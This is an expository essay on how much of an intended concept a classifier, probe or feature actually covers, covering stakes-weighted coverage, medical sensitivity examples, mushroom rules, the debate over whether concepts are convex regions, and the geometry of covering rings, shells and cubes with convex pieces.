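# How much of a concept a learned representation covers, and whether the missed cases are safe

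## What it means to cover a concept

Many computer systems depend on a concept that somebody has had to define, such as "unwanted mail" for a spam filter, "fracture" for a radiology program, or, in some cases, "harmful request" for a rule that an AI assistant may follow. The makers rarely write out every case they have in mind. They train a classifier on examples, look inside a neural network for a feature that responds to the concept, or write a specification in words. The result usually captures only part of what they meant, and coverage measures how large that part is. The remaining question is how many cases the system can safely miss, and which ones. A detector that finds 99 of every 100 cases can be very good or close to useless, depending on which cases it misses.

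### Extent and learned region

The extent of a concept, written C, is the set of all cases that its makers intend it to include, whether or not anyone has listed them. The learned region, L, is the set of cases that the classifier, feature or specification in fact treats as belonging to the concept. A missed case is in C but not in L, and the missed cases together form the uncovered region, or gap. A wrongly included case is in L but not in C. Coverage is the probability that a case lies in L, given that it lies in C:

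coverage = P(x ∈ L | x ∈ C)

Machine-learning researchers call this quantity recall, and doctors call it sensitivity. Wrongly included cases don't affect it, so a region that includes everything has 100% coverage. A coverage figure therefore means little unless we also know what L includes by mistake.

*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) adapts an example from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* that shows how C and L can differ. A program has to learn which days are good for tennis. Each day has a sky (sunny, cloudy or rainy), a temperature (warm or cold), a humidity (normal or high) and a wind (strong or weak), which makes 24 possible days. The program sees two sunny, warm, humid days that were good and one rainy, cold, humid day that was bad. The narrowest simple rule that fits these observations accepts only sunny, warm, humid days, which are 2 of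 the 24. A rule that accepts every warm day, 12 of the 24, fits equally well.

If the makers meant "warm days" and all 24 days are equally common, the narrow rule covers 2 of the 12 warm days, or 17%, and includes nothing wrongly. If they meant only those two days and the program learned the wide rule, it would cover both but wrongly include ten others. The program's built-in preference for narrow or wide rules determines which error it makes, because the three observations cannot.

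### Regions inside a network

For tennis days, a region is just a list, but in a neural network it is closer to a literal region of space. When the network processes an input, each unit in a layer takes on a numerical value, called its activation. A layer of a thousand units produces a thousand numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a single point. The space of all such points is the layer's activation space.

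A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading at one layer without altering the network. They fitted probes at successive layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and the probes' error in classifying photographs fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer probed. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the input as a yes if the total is above zero. The sets of activations classified as yes therefore all lie on one side of a flat boundary.

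Everything on one side of a flat boundary is a convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A solid ball is convex and a crescent is not. If two points both give the probe a total above zero, every point between them does too, since its total lies between theirs. A linear probe thus has a convex learned region in activation space whatever the shape of the extent. (Whether concepts themselves are convex is a separate dispute.)

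Features can also be learned without labels. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features, called latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for "starts with S" that responds to 95% of the word fragments beginning with S and fails on an arbitrary 5%. Its coverage is 95%, and someone who saw only the cases it catches could not predict which ones it misses.

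### The figure depends on the distribution

The share of a concept's cases that a representation covers depends on the distribution, meaning how often each case comes up. Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), a founding paper of the mathematical theory of learning, built this into its definition of success. A learning procedure succeeds if it very probably produces a program that accepts no case outside the concept and rejects only a small share of the cases inside. That share is measured under a distribution D, which represents how often each positive example occurs in nature. The user chooses a number h, and with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the missed cases have a total probability of at most 1/h. At h = 100, that is at least a 99% chance of at least 99% coverage, with L wholly inside C. Valiant also described a version that tolerates wrongly included cases, which needs a second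 distribution over the cases outside the concept.

The guarantee limits only the total probability of the missed cases, which may otherwise be of any sort. Valiant illustrated this with an urn that holds S kinds of marble. With the same confidence, 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to see kinds that make up all but 1/h of the urn. For ten kinds and h = 100, this is about 2,900 draws.

In medicine, the same test can have very different sensitivity in different groups of patients. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, looked for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in shipyard workers in Portugal and hospital outpatients in Mozambique, all with indigestion. Using a DNA test as the standard, they measured how many of the infections it found were also visible under the microscope. Microscopy caught 100 of 104 in the Portuguese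 group (96.2%) and 63 of 95 in the Mozambican group (66.3%). The same experienced pathologists assessed the samples from both countries. Lunet and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that light infections, which are easy to overlook, were more common in Mozambique. Among patients positive on both tests, 20.6% had a mild density of bacteria there, compared with 5.0% in Portugal. The two groups' DNA samples were prepared differently, which weakens the comparison, but Lunet and colleagues argue that any infections the DNA test missed in Mozambique would make microscopy's true sensitivity there even lower.

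Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, call this the spectrum effect. A test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity where the disease is rarer. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* attributes the problem to the usual definition of sensitivity, which refers to the people who have the disease without specifying a population. A coverage figure reported without a distribution has the same problem.

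Coverage can also differ between groups within one population. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, re-examined a hip-fracture detector with an overall sensitivity of 98.1% on 643 fractures. On the 38 fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle, sensitivity was 90.0%. Those 38 are 6% of the fractures but, from these figures, roughly three in ten of the misses. In a clinic that saw mostly subtle fractures, the detector's sensitivity would be noticeably lower than the overall figure suggests.

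### Counting by stakes

The same researchers found a more troubling pattern in a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had one. They scored the model by the probability that it ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is random guessing. The score was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without. The overall score of 0.87 came mostly from the patients who least needed the model, because a collapsed lung is usually benign once treated but can kill if it isn't.

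*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) reports that models trained for good average performance are prone to doing badly on some groups of cases, and that this is hard to fix without knowing which groups those are. A method that guessed the hidden groups by clustering cut the error rate on the worst group by 22% on average, compared with 51% for a method that had the true group labels.

Stakes-weighted coverage brings such differences into the figure by counting each case in proportion to the harm of getting it wrong. Let c(x) be the cost of missing case x, and let 1(x ∈ L) equal 1 if the case lies in the learned region and 0 if it does not. Then:

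stakes-weighted coverage = E[c(x) · 1(x ∈ L) | x ∈ C] / E[c(x) | x ∈ C]

where E stands for the average over the distribution of cases. Take 100 equally likely cases, of which 99 cost 1 each if missed and one costs 1,000. The total at stake is 1,099. A detector that misses only the last case has coverage of 99% and stakes-weighted coverage of 99/1,099, or about 9%. A detector that misses one of the cheap cases instead also has coverage of 99%, and its stakes-weighted coverage is 1,098/1,099, or 99.9%.

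Work on classifiers with unequal costs already uses a closely related measure. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015) describes a normalised cost, which is the total cost of a classifier's errors divided by the cost of getting every case wrong. For the detector that misses the expensive case, this is 1,000/1,099, or 91%, and its stakes-weighted coverage is the remaining 9%. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) explains that the rule with the lowest expected cost under one distribution makes the fewest errors under another, in which each case's probability is reweighted in proportion to its cost. Stakes-weighted coverage is therefore ordinary coverage under the reweighted distribution, where the expensive case's probability rises from 1% to 91%.

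The weighted score is only as accurate as the weight given to each case. If the hundredth case had a weight of 100 instead of 1,000, the first detector would score about 50%; at 10,000, it would score about 1%. If nobody had thought of the hundredth case, it would appear in neither sum, and the detector would score 100% despite missing it.

### Three roles for a learned concept

Whether a missed case is dangerous depends on what people use the concept for, although we have treated missed cases as dangerous so far. The concept "safe to eat", applied to wild mushrooms, shows why.

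One use of a learned concept is to detect forbidden cases. The *Mushroom Database* (1987), which many researchers have used to test learning programs, describes 8,124 hypothetical specimens, 4,208 of them edible and 3,916 poisonous. Its notes include a rule from Wlodzislaw Duch and colleagues that a mushroom is poisonous unless it smells of almond or anise or has no smell. The rule classifies 98.52% of the specimens correctly. Its only errors are 120 poisonous specimens that it misses, so it covers 96.9% of "poisonous". A forager who eats whatever the rule does not flag will eat any of those 120 that turn up. Missed cases are therefore the harmful errors in a detector like this, since wrongly flagging an edible mushroom would only waste food.

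The other way to forage is to eat only what is on a list of permitted cases. The French health and food safety agency ANSES gives essentially this advice in *Mushroom picking* (2025), which tells people to pick only mushrooms they know perfectly well and to leave anything doubtful uneaten. Such a list leaves out many edible species, but the forager only misses out on some food. The harm comes from wrongly including a poisonous mushroom. Between July and December 2024, 1,363 people with symptoms contacted French poison control centres after eating mushrooms. Of these cases, 3.1% were severe, including three deaths. The most serious mix-ups often involved the death cap, which people can mistake for an edible parasol. ANSES also advises against relying on recognition apps. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a clinical review, agrees that the apps are too inaccurate for safe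 use and adds that they can give false reassurance.

Suppose neither forager has heard of a particular poisonous species. The forager with the list of safe mushrooms leaves it in the wood, while the one with the list of poisonous mushrooms takes it home. The same gap in knowledge is harmless to the first and could be fatal to the second, because the first rejects unrecognised mushrooms and the second accepts them. Renaming a list does not change how unrecognised cases are treated. Duch's rule can be restated as a rule for edible mushrooms that accepts anything smelling of almond, anise or nothing. The restated rule covers every edible specimen in the data, but it wrongly includes the 120 poisonous ones that the original missed. The database's compilers chose the cautious direction when they put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class.

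A person or a program can also use a learned concept as a target, by searching for whatever scores highest on it. The search then passes over good options among the missed cases. Wrongly included cases are more dangerous than their frequency suggests, because the search may favour them. About one in 36 of the specimens that pass the turned-round rule is poisonous, and someone who picks among them at random runs that risk each time. But if a buyer pays by the kilo for anything that passes, and one of the poisonous species is the heaviest and easiest to find, pickers may gather mostly poisonous mushrooms, even though the rule and the mushrooms in the wood have not changed.

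Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a milder example of the same kind. Developers usually train them to do well on two proxies, sparsity (few latents active at once) and fidelity (accurate reconstruction of the activations). Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that gains on the proxies did not reliably bring better practical performance. They also point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one active at a time, could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and give no useful insight into the network, yet it would rank first on both proxies. The Matryoshka SAE scored slightly worse than others on the proxies but was substantially better at separating one concept from another, so a developer who looked only at the proxies would have rejected it.

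## Are concepts convex regions?

A linear probe always has a convex learned region, but the extent that its makers want to capture could have any shape. If the extent is also convex, it is much easier to cover, because any point between two known cases is also a case. The makers can then include the whole convex hull of their examples, the smallest convex set that contains them all, without including anything that isn't a case. If the extent has a bend or a hole, the hull can include points that aren't cases. The best-known argument that human concepts are convex comes from Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University.

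### A space of qualities

Gärdenfors treats concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are the ways things can differ, such as hue, brightness or weight. Each object is a point, and objects that seem alike lie close together. He groups dimensions that only make sense together into domains. Colour is one domain, because nothing has a hue without also having some brightness. In his theory, a natural property such as "red" is a convex region of one domain. A concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains, including colour, shape and taste. It also includes how much each domain matters and how the regions vary together.

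The claim covers only natural concepts. Strößner's *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces* explains these as concepts that stand out to people and are likely to get a word in their language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a famous unnatural concept, "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue after it. On a chart of hue against time, the halfway point between an early green thing and a late blue one is turquoise, which isn't grue on any date. A convex region would have to include that point, so Gärdenfors's theory rules out "grue" as a natural concept.

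Gärdenfors gives several reasons for expecting convexity. Studies of colours, tastes and vowels suggest that people divide these domains into convex regions. Convexity would also explain how people learn from few examples, because someone who has seen a dark red and a light red called "red" can infer that the shades between them are red. He and Massimo Warglien argue that convex regions help speakers settle on shared meanings. The psychologist Roger Shepard had argued that evolution would favour mental regions without oddly shaped boundaries, and Gärdenfors adds that convex regions take less memory and effort to learn and use.

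### Prototypes, "and" and "or"

The main argument for convexity starts from prototypes, where a concept's prototype is its most typical example. People regard a robin as a more typical bird than an eagle, and an eagle as more typical than a chicken. If a mind stores only the prototype of each concept and assigns each new object to the concept with the nearest prototype, then with ordinary straight-line distance every concept has a convex region.

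The proof takes a few lines. An object x is nearer to prototype p than to prototype q when

|x − p|² < |x − q|²

Multiplying out both sides gives |x|² − 2x·p + |p|² on the left and |x|² − 2x·q + |q|² on the right. The |x|² cancels, which leaves

2x·(q − p) < |q|² − |p|²

The left side is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, as in a linear probe, so the boundary between the two prototypes is flat. With more prototypes, the region around p is the set of points on p's side of every such boundary. Each side of a flat boundary is convex, and the intersection of convex sets is convex, so the region is convex too.

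The same fact explains why "and" preserves convexity. Suppose a city offers free bus travel to people who are over 65 and earn less than £20,000. Anyone whose age and income lie between those of two people who qualify will also qualify. "Or" does not always preserve convexity. If the city offers free travel to people under 16 or over 65, a ten-year-old and a seventy-year-old both qualify, but a forty-year-old, halfway between them, does not.

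Many concepts that people want a computer to learn cover several kinds of thing. "Unwanted mail", for example, includes scams, bulk advertising and chain letters. Even if each kind forms a convex region, their union may not, because a message halfway between a scam and a chain letter could be an ordinary letter from a friend.

### The case against convexity

Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that none of Gärdenfors's reasons establishes that concepts have to be convex. He first questions the argument from prototypes. If an object belongs to a concept, anything on the straight line between it and the prototype should belong too, since it is even more typical. This only requires the region to be star-shaped, meaning that it contains a point from which straight lines to all its other points stay inside. A plus sign is star-shaped around its centre, but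 it isn't convex, because a line from the tip of the top arm to the tip of the right arm passes outside it. A mind with star-shaped concepts would still find some members more typical than others and could still save effort by storing only prototypes.

The proof above shows that filing by the nearest prototype makes regions convex as well as star-shaped when distance is measured in a straight line. Hernández-Conde doubts that the evidence shows people judge similarity that way. The main alternative, city-block distance, adds up the differences along each dimension. Put one prototype at (0, 0) and another at (8, 4). The point (5, 0) is 5 from the first and 7 from the second, and (1, 8) is 9 from the first and 11 from the second, so both belong to the first concept. The point halfway between them, (3, 4), is 7 from the first prototype and only 5 from the second, so it belongs to the second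 concept, and the first concept's region is not convex.

Even with straight-line distance, regions can fail to be convex if some concepts carry more weight than others. Hernández-Conde suggests that the weight might depend on how many examples a concept is based on. Suppose two prototypes lie on a line at 0 and 3, and distances from the first count double. The first concept then covers everything between −3 and 1. The second covers the rest of the line, in two pieces on either side of the first. On a flat surface, the second concept would surround the first.

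He also points out that much of Gärdenfors's evidence comes from perception, especially of colour, and may not carry over to other domains. Strößner similarly says that an evolutionary argument by the linguist Gerhard Jäger supports convexity for colour terms but doesn't easily apply to nouns such as "apple" that span several domains. Concepts such as "fracture" or "harmful request" are even less like colour.

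Some researchers have kept Gärdenfors's framework but dropped the requirement that concepts be convex. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, build concepts from star-shaped sets with blurred edges.

Gärdenfors (2019) accepts in his reply, *Convexity is an empirical law in the theory of conceptual spaces*, that prototypes require only star-shaped regions. He says he never meant convexity to follow from prototypes, and proposes it as a stronger hypothesis that observation could refute. He takes the long list of possible counterexamples as a sign of how much the theory predicts. Some concepts fit the hypothesis without having a prototype. For example, there is no typical "heavy" thing, but the range of heavy weights is convex.

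This is a reasonable defence of a scientific theory, but it is less helpful to someone building a detector, because a law that holds for most natural concepts doesn't guarantee that a particular list of cases has no gaps. The hypothesis also can't be tested until someone has fixed the dimensions of the space, because a clever enough choice of dimensions can make almost any concept convex. For example, people under 16 or over 65 form two separate regions on a scale of age. If we instead measure how far each person's age is from 40.5, they form a single convex region, containing everyone more than 24.5 years away. Psychologists try to fix the dimensions by asking people which things seem alike. In a neural network, training fixes them, so researchers can examine the space directly.

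### Testing convexity inside networks

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested for convexity in networks that handle five kinds of data. Each network was first pretrained on unlabelled data. To see how the pretrained network divided the data into classes, they froze it and trained a single linear layer on top. They compared it with a fine-tuned version, in which training on the labelled examples had changed the network itself.

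One of the two tests measures Euclidean convexity. It takes two inputs that the network put in the same class and records their activations at some layer. It then feeds ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between those activations through the rest of the network and counts how many the network puts in that class. The score for a class is the average over many such pairs.

The other test, graph convexity, follows the data because a straight line may pass through parts of activation space that no real input reaches. It links each input to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest route through these links between two members of a class. The score is the share of intermediate inputs on that route that belong to the same class. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no route scores 0.

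Graph scores depend on the number of classes. With random labels, the score is about one divided by that number, which gives the baselines in this table. The last two columns show each network's classification accuracy.

| Data | Classes | Graph score with random labels | Accuracy, frozen network | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Wrist movements | 4 | 25% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
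| Spoken digits | 10 | 10% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 5% | 60% | about 69% |
| Blood cells | 8 | 12.5% | 85.3% | 93.5% |

All the convexity scores were well above the random baselines before and after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning generally raised them. The classes were already partly convex in networks trained without labels.

Tětková and colleagues also asked whether classes that are more convex before fine-tuning are better covered afterwards, as measured by the network's recall. In the *Nature Communications* version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), the correlation between graph convexity and later recall is 0.265 across the 1,000 classes of photographs. This is a weak relationship, accounting for about 7% of the variation between classes. Three estimates of the number of dimensions that a class needs predicted recall less well, with correlations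 below 0.09.

The link between graph convexity and recall varies widely across kinds of data. Convexity in the last layer accounts for 12% of the variation in recall for newsgroup posts, 18% for blood cells and under 1% for spoken digits, where the fine-tuned network made almost no mistakes and so left little variation to explain. The figure for wrist movements is 69%, but it is based on only four classes. For all five kinds together, it is 27%. Some of that may come from differences between the datasets, because having few classes tends in itself to raise a dataset's convexity scores.

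Judging by the published figures, convexity would be a poor guide to which classes of photographs a network will cover well. Some descriptions make these results sound stronger than they are. Lars Kai Hansen, who led the research, told Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, that convexity might be a fundamental property that emerges as machines learn, and that it could indicate how well a model will learn a particular task.

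### Convex by construction

In the last layer of a typical classifier, convexity is guaranteed. The network works out a total for each class in the same way as a linear probe. A function called softmax then turns the totals into probabilities, and the class with the highest total gets the highest probability. Write aₖ(x) for the total of class k at a point x. Suppose that two points x and y both fall in class k, so that aₖ is higher than every other total at both. At a point a fraction t of the way from x to y, each total is a weighted average of its values at the two ends:

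aⱼ(x + t(y − x)) = (1 − t)·aⱼ(x) + t·aⱼ(y)

Since aₖ is largest at both ends of the line, it is largest everywhere along it. So every class region in the last layer is convex, and the proof doesn't depend on what the classes mean or whether the network has learned them well. A network trained on shuffled labels would also score 100% for Euclidean convexity in that layer.

The photograph network shows that convexity is a poor measure of coverage. The test set has the same number of photographs in each class, so accuracy equals the average coverage of the thousand classes. Fine-tuning raised this average from 46.8% to 83.6%, but the last-layer regions were perfectly convex both before and after.

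Earlier layers have no such guarantee, because the layers that follow can produce regions of almost any shape, including regions in several pieces. Convexity in the earlier layers is therefore an empirical finding. In the pretrained network for wrist movements, for example, the Euclidean score was already about 80% at the first layer measured. But Tětková and colleagues wanted to study the network's own decisions, so they computed these scores from the labels it assigns. If it mistakes a cat for a fox, that picture counts as a fox. The scores therefore measure the convexity of the learned region. They don't measure whether the extent is convex or how much of it the network has missed.

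Graph convexity in the last layer was below 100%, in some cases by a wide margin, even though Euclidean convexity there is perfect. Tětková and colleagues think a likely reason, at least for the wrist movements, is that a class can consist of several separate clusters. A flat-sided region can enclose two clusters and the empty space between them. The network will assign any input that lands in that space to the class, although it may have had no training examples there.

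Some models have convexity built in. *The Conceptual VAE* (Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on pictures of coloured shapes and had it represent each concept, such as "red", as a bell-shaped curve along one dimension. Such a concept has no sharp edge, but wherever we set the cut-off, the points where the curve is above it form a single unbroken interval. The model therefore couldn't have represented "red or green" as one concept in this way.

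### Human categories

To learn about a concept's extent, researchers have to measure categories that people have drawn. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) measured the graph convexity of 27 broad categories of everyday objects, defined by volunteers, in three families of image networks, each in two sizes. Last-layer scores ranged from 20% to 59% before fine-tuning, and from 65% to 73% after fine-tuning on a separate set of photographs and labels. Random labels would score about 4% by the usual rule, so the human categories are far more convex than chance would make them. Even after fine-tuning, more than a quarter of the stops on a typical route between two members of a category belonged to some other category.

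The same study tested whether networks with more convex concepts also match human similarity judgments more closely. Volunteers had looked at sets of three pictures and picked the odd one out. For each network, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the third as the network's choice. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time, and people match each other 67% of the time.

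In the first half of the networks' layers, convexity and agreement with people rose together. In the late layers of the fine-tuned networks, the two were strongly negatively correlated. On average, fine-tuning raised last-layer convexity by 27 percentage points but changed agreement with people by less than one point. Agreement rose by 10 points in one network and fell by 7 in another. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that a network trained to classify only has to keep the classes apart. People see an apple as more like a lemon than like a car, but a classifier can ignore this and still put each of the three in a convex region.

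They also tried the reverse, adjusting the activations so that similarity in the networks matched people's judgments more closely. In the pretrained networks, agreement with people rose by about 14 points and convexity by about 3, though convexity fell slightly in one of the six. Closer agreement therefore seems to make human categories a little more convex, but greater convexity is not a sign that a network has learned the concept people had in mind.

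### Regions spanned by archetypes

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a more specific way concepts could become convex. They studied DINOv2, an image network that cuts a picture into small patches and computes a set of activations for each. One of its basic components, the attention head, produces a weighted average of several inputs. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the average always lies in the convex hull of the inputs. The network runs several heads side by side and adds their outputs.

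They therefore suggest that a patch's activations are a sum of a few blends, each within its own convex region. The corners of a region are extreme examples, or archetypes. A patch of rabbit fur might lie near "rabbit" among the animals, near "brown" among the colours and near "fluffy" among the textures. On this view, a concept is an archetype or a region spanned by a few of them. If the training data never includes one of the archetypes, the learned representation doesn't cover the part of the concept near that corner.

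Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that they say are compatible with the idea but don't prove it. Blends of only ten archetypes per image reproduced the activations about as accurately as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents. However, each image could have its own archetypes, while the autoencoder had to use the same set of latents for every image. The archetypes also tended to be active in groups, as the proposal predicts. Finally, a straight line between the activations of two patches soon left the area where real activations lie, while a route through neighbouring patches stayed close to that area.

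The third result is harder to interpret than the other two. A sum of convex sets is convex, so if every patch blended the same groups of archetypes, a straight line between two patches would stay inside the region. The result fits the proposal because different patches can use different groups, which makes the whole space a union of convex regions, and a union need not be convex. There may also be many ways to split the same activations into blends. Fel and colleagues show that one layer's activations are generally not enough to identify the right split, so two researchers could find different archetypes in the same network.

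If concepts are bounded regions of this kind, a linear probe covers too much space. Its score keeps rising in one direction without limit, past the archetype and into activations that no picture produces. Fel and colleagues think this could explain why the benefit levels off and sometimes reverses when researchers push a network's activations along a feature's direction to strengthen the concept.

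## Why irregular concepts resist convex coverage

No single convex region can exactly fit a concept with a hole or a bend. A region that stays inside the concept has to stop at the hole, so it misses the cases on the other side, while a region that contains every case also contains whatever is in the hole. The representation's makers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. The size of these errors depends partly on the concept's shape, and often much more on its number of dimensions.

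### A ring on a map

Suppose a school runs a bus for pupils who live between one and two miles away, since those who live closer can walk. On a map, the homes that qualify lie in a ring around the school. If two miles counts as one unit, the ring lies between circles of radius 0.5 and 1, and its area is π(1 − 0.25), or about 2.36. Assume homes are spread evenly across the map.

A convex region inside the ring can't overlap the hole, which is itself convex. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap, so the region must lie on one side of some line, with the hole on the other. The best such line just touches the inner circle. The region can then fill the whole slice of the ring beyond the line, which has an area of

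π/3 − √3/4 ≈ 0.614

This is 26% of the ring. Balko, Jelínek and colleagues (2014), in *On the Beer index of convexity and its variants*, call this figure the convexity ratio, the share of a shape that its largest convex subset contains. The ring's convex hull is the full disc, which covers every qualifying home, but only 75% of the disc's area belongs to the ring.

Several convex pieces cover much more of the ring than one does. Three slices placed evenly around the hole cover 78% of the ring, six cover 96.6% and twelve cover 99.2%. From there, doubling the number of slices cuts the uncovered share to about a quarter of what it was, and 34 slices are enough for 99.9%. The missed homes are all close to the hole. With twelve slices, they are all less than 1.04 miles from the school, so the pieces miss the cases most like the exceptions.

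No finite number of convex pieces can cover the ring completely. Two homes exactly one mile from the school both qualify, but the straight line between them passes through the hole, so no convex piece inside the ring can contain both. Every point on the inner circle therefore needs its own piece, and there are infinitely many such points. *On the Largest Convexity Number of Co-Finite Sets in the Plane* (Keller and Perles, 2026) uses the same principle. If no two points in a collection can be joined by a straight line that stays inside the shape, covering the shape takes at least as many convex pieces as there are points in the collection.

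### The same shape in 100 dimensions

The readings from a machine with 100 sensors can be treated as a point in 100 dimensions. If "faulty" means that the readings, taken together, are too far from their normal values, the faulty cases surround the normal ones. Suppose the faulty cases are spread uniformly through a shell between distances of 0.5 and 1 from the centre.

The volume of a ball in 100 dimensions grows with the 100th power of its radius, so the hole takes up only 0.5¹⁰⁰ of the full ball, or about 8 parts in 10³¹. The hull is almost perfect when measured by volume, but it would be useless as a fault detector because it includes all the normal readings, which make up nearly all of a working machine's output.

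A convex region inside the shell has the opposite problem. A flat boundary again separates it from the hole, so it must fit inside a cap, the part of the full ball that lies beyond that boundary. Let the boundary touch the hole at the point p, which is 0.5 from the centre along the first coordinate. A point x in the cap has x₁ ≥ 0.5 and |x|² ≤ 1, so its squared distance from p is

|x|² − x₁ + 0.25 ≤ 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75

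So the whole cap fits in a ball of radius √0.75 around p. That ball has (√0.75)¹⁰⁰ = 0.75⁵⁰ of the full ball's volume, which is less than one millionth. Even if the pieces never overlapped, covering the shell would take at least about 1.8 million of them.

This is a generous estimate, because the cap fills only a small part of the ball around p. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) gives a sharper bound, which shows that the cap's share is below 4 in 100 million. The minimum number of pieces then rises to about 25 million, and covering even half the shell takes more than 12 million.

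| Dimensions | Share of the shell in its largest convex piece | Share of the hull that belongs to the shell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 75% |
| 10 | about 4% | 99.9% |
| 100 | under 0.000004% | all but 8 parts in 10³¹ |

The largest piece shrinks as dimensions are added because a flat boundary that clears the hole leaves only cases at least 0.5 from the centre in one direction. Many points on a disc meet that condition, but few do in 100 dimensions. There, a random point is typically about 0.1 from the centre in any given direction, since its total distance is spread across all 100 dimensions.

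One convex piece can cover more of the shell when the hole is smaller. If the hole's radius were 0.1 instead of 0.5, one piece could cover about 16% of the 100-dimensional shell. But even an exception with no volume can greatly reduce coverage. If the concept is the full ball except for its centre, any convex piece has to lie on one side of a flat boundary through the centre, so it covers at most half the concept. The hull covers the whole concept and wrongly includes only one point. Most makers would choose the hull, unless including that point would be very harmful.

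### A ball inside a cube

A convex concept can also be hard to cover if the learned region has the wrong convex shape. Suppose a part passes inspection when each of its measurements is within its tolerance. If we scale each measurement so that its tolerance is one unit either way, the acceptable parts fill a square for two measurements, a cube for three, and a hypercube for more. Now suppose a classifier instead accepts parts whose overall distance from the ideal part is at most one unit. Its learned region is the largest ball that fits inside the cube.

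With two measurements, the ball covers 78.5% of the acceptable parts, and with three it covers 52%. With ten it covers 0.25%, and with 100 about 2 in 10⁷⁰. The parts it misses are towards the corners of the cube. A ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, each about 3.2 units from the centre, while the ball's radius is one unit.

Enlarging the ball to cover more acceptable parts also brings in unacceptable ones. In ten dimensions, a ball that reaches all the cube's corners covers every acceptable part, but the cube fills only 0.4% of the ball's volume. A ball with a radius of about 1.8 covers roughly half the cube, and about half of that ball lies outside the cube. Twenty linear probes, two for each measurement, could mark out the same cube exactly. Classifying by distance from a prototype is therefore a poor way to learn a concept that consists of many separate requirements, even though the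 concept is convex.

### "Or", "unless" and exceptions

Everyday definitions can produce these shapes by using "or", which joins separate regions. Suppose a concept consists of ten equally common kinds of case, each forming a convex region far from the others. One convex piece then covers at most 10% of the concept, and ten pieces cover it exactly. The number of pieces needed grows only as fast as the number of kinds, which is manageable as long as the makers know what the kinds are.

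This can happen even when the kinds aren't separate. Balko and colleagues describe a shape made of thin triangles that spread out from a single point, like the ribs of a fan. The shape is star-shaped, and according to Hernández-Conde, prototypes require only that a concept be star-shaped. With 100 triangles, no convex piece covers more than 1% of the shape.

An "unless" clause removes cases from a concept. Removing a whole neighbourhood, as with the school bus, can leave a ring or a shell. When the exceptions are isolated cases, the number of convex pieces needed to cover the rest depends on how many exceptions there are. Keller and Perles studied how many convex pieces it takes to cover a plane with n points missing. If the missing points are the corners of a convex polygon and n is at least four, the answer is (n + 5)/2, rounded down, which gives 7 pieces for 10 exceptions and 52 for 100.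 For exceptions in other positions, with no three in a straight line, they proved that 7n/11 + 4 pieces are always enough, so 100 exceptions need at most 67. The exact worst case is still unknown.

Covering a concept exactly can take far more convex pieces than covering nearly all of it. In an example from the same paper, the exceptions are points on a square grid. On a 100 by 100 grid, every point is an exception unless its row and column numbers are both even. The concept contains the other 2,500 grid points and all the space between and around the grid points. Only 202 straight strips, running across and down, are needed to cover everything except the grid points. But the line between any two of the 2,500 points passes through an exception, so no convex piece can contain both, and covering them all takes at least 2,500 pieces.

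Those points have no area, so the 202 strips would have 100% coverage by area. If one of the points were a very high-stakes case, stakes-weighted coverage could be close to zero.

Testing pairs of cases can also miss exceptions. The Beer index is the probability that the straight line between two random points of a shape stays inside it, which resembles the Euclidean convexity score that Tětková and colleagues computed for neural networks. Balko and colleagues give an extreme example, a square with every point removed whose coordinates are both rational. The line between two random points of this shape almost certainly avoids the removed points, so the Beer index is 1. But the removed points are so densely packed that no convex subset has any area, so the convexity ratio is 0. For flat shapes without holes, Balko and colleagues proved that the Beer index is at most 180 times the convexity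 ratio. A high index therefore guarantees a convex piece of some size, but even an index of 1 guarantees only a piece with about 0.6% of the shape's area.

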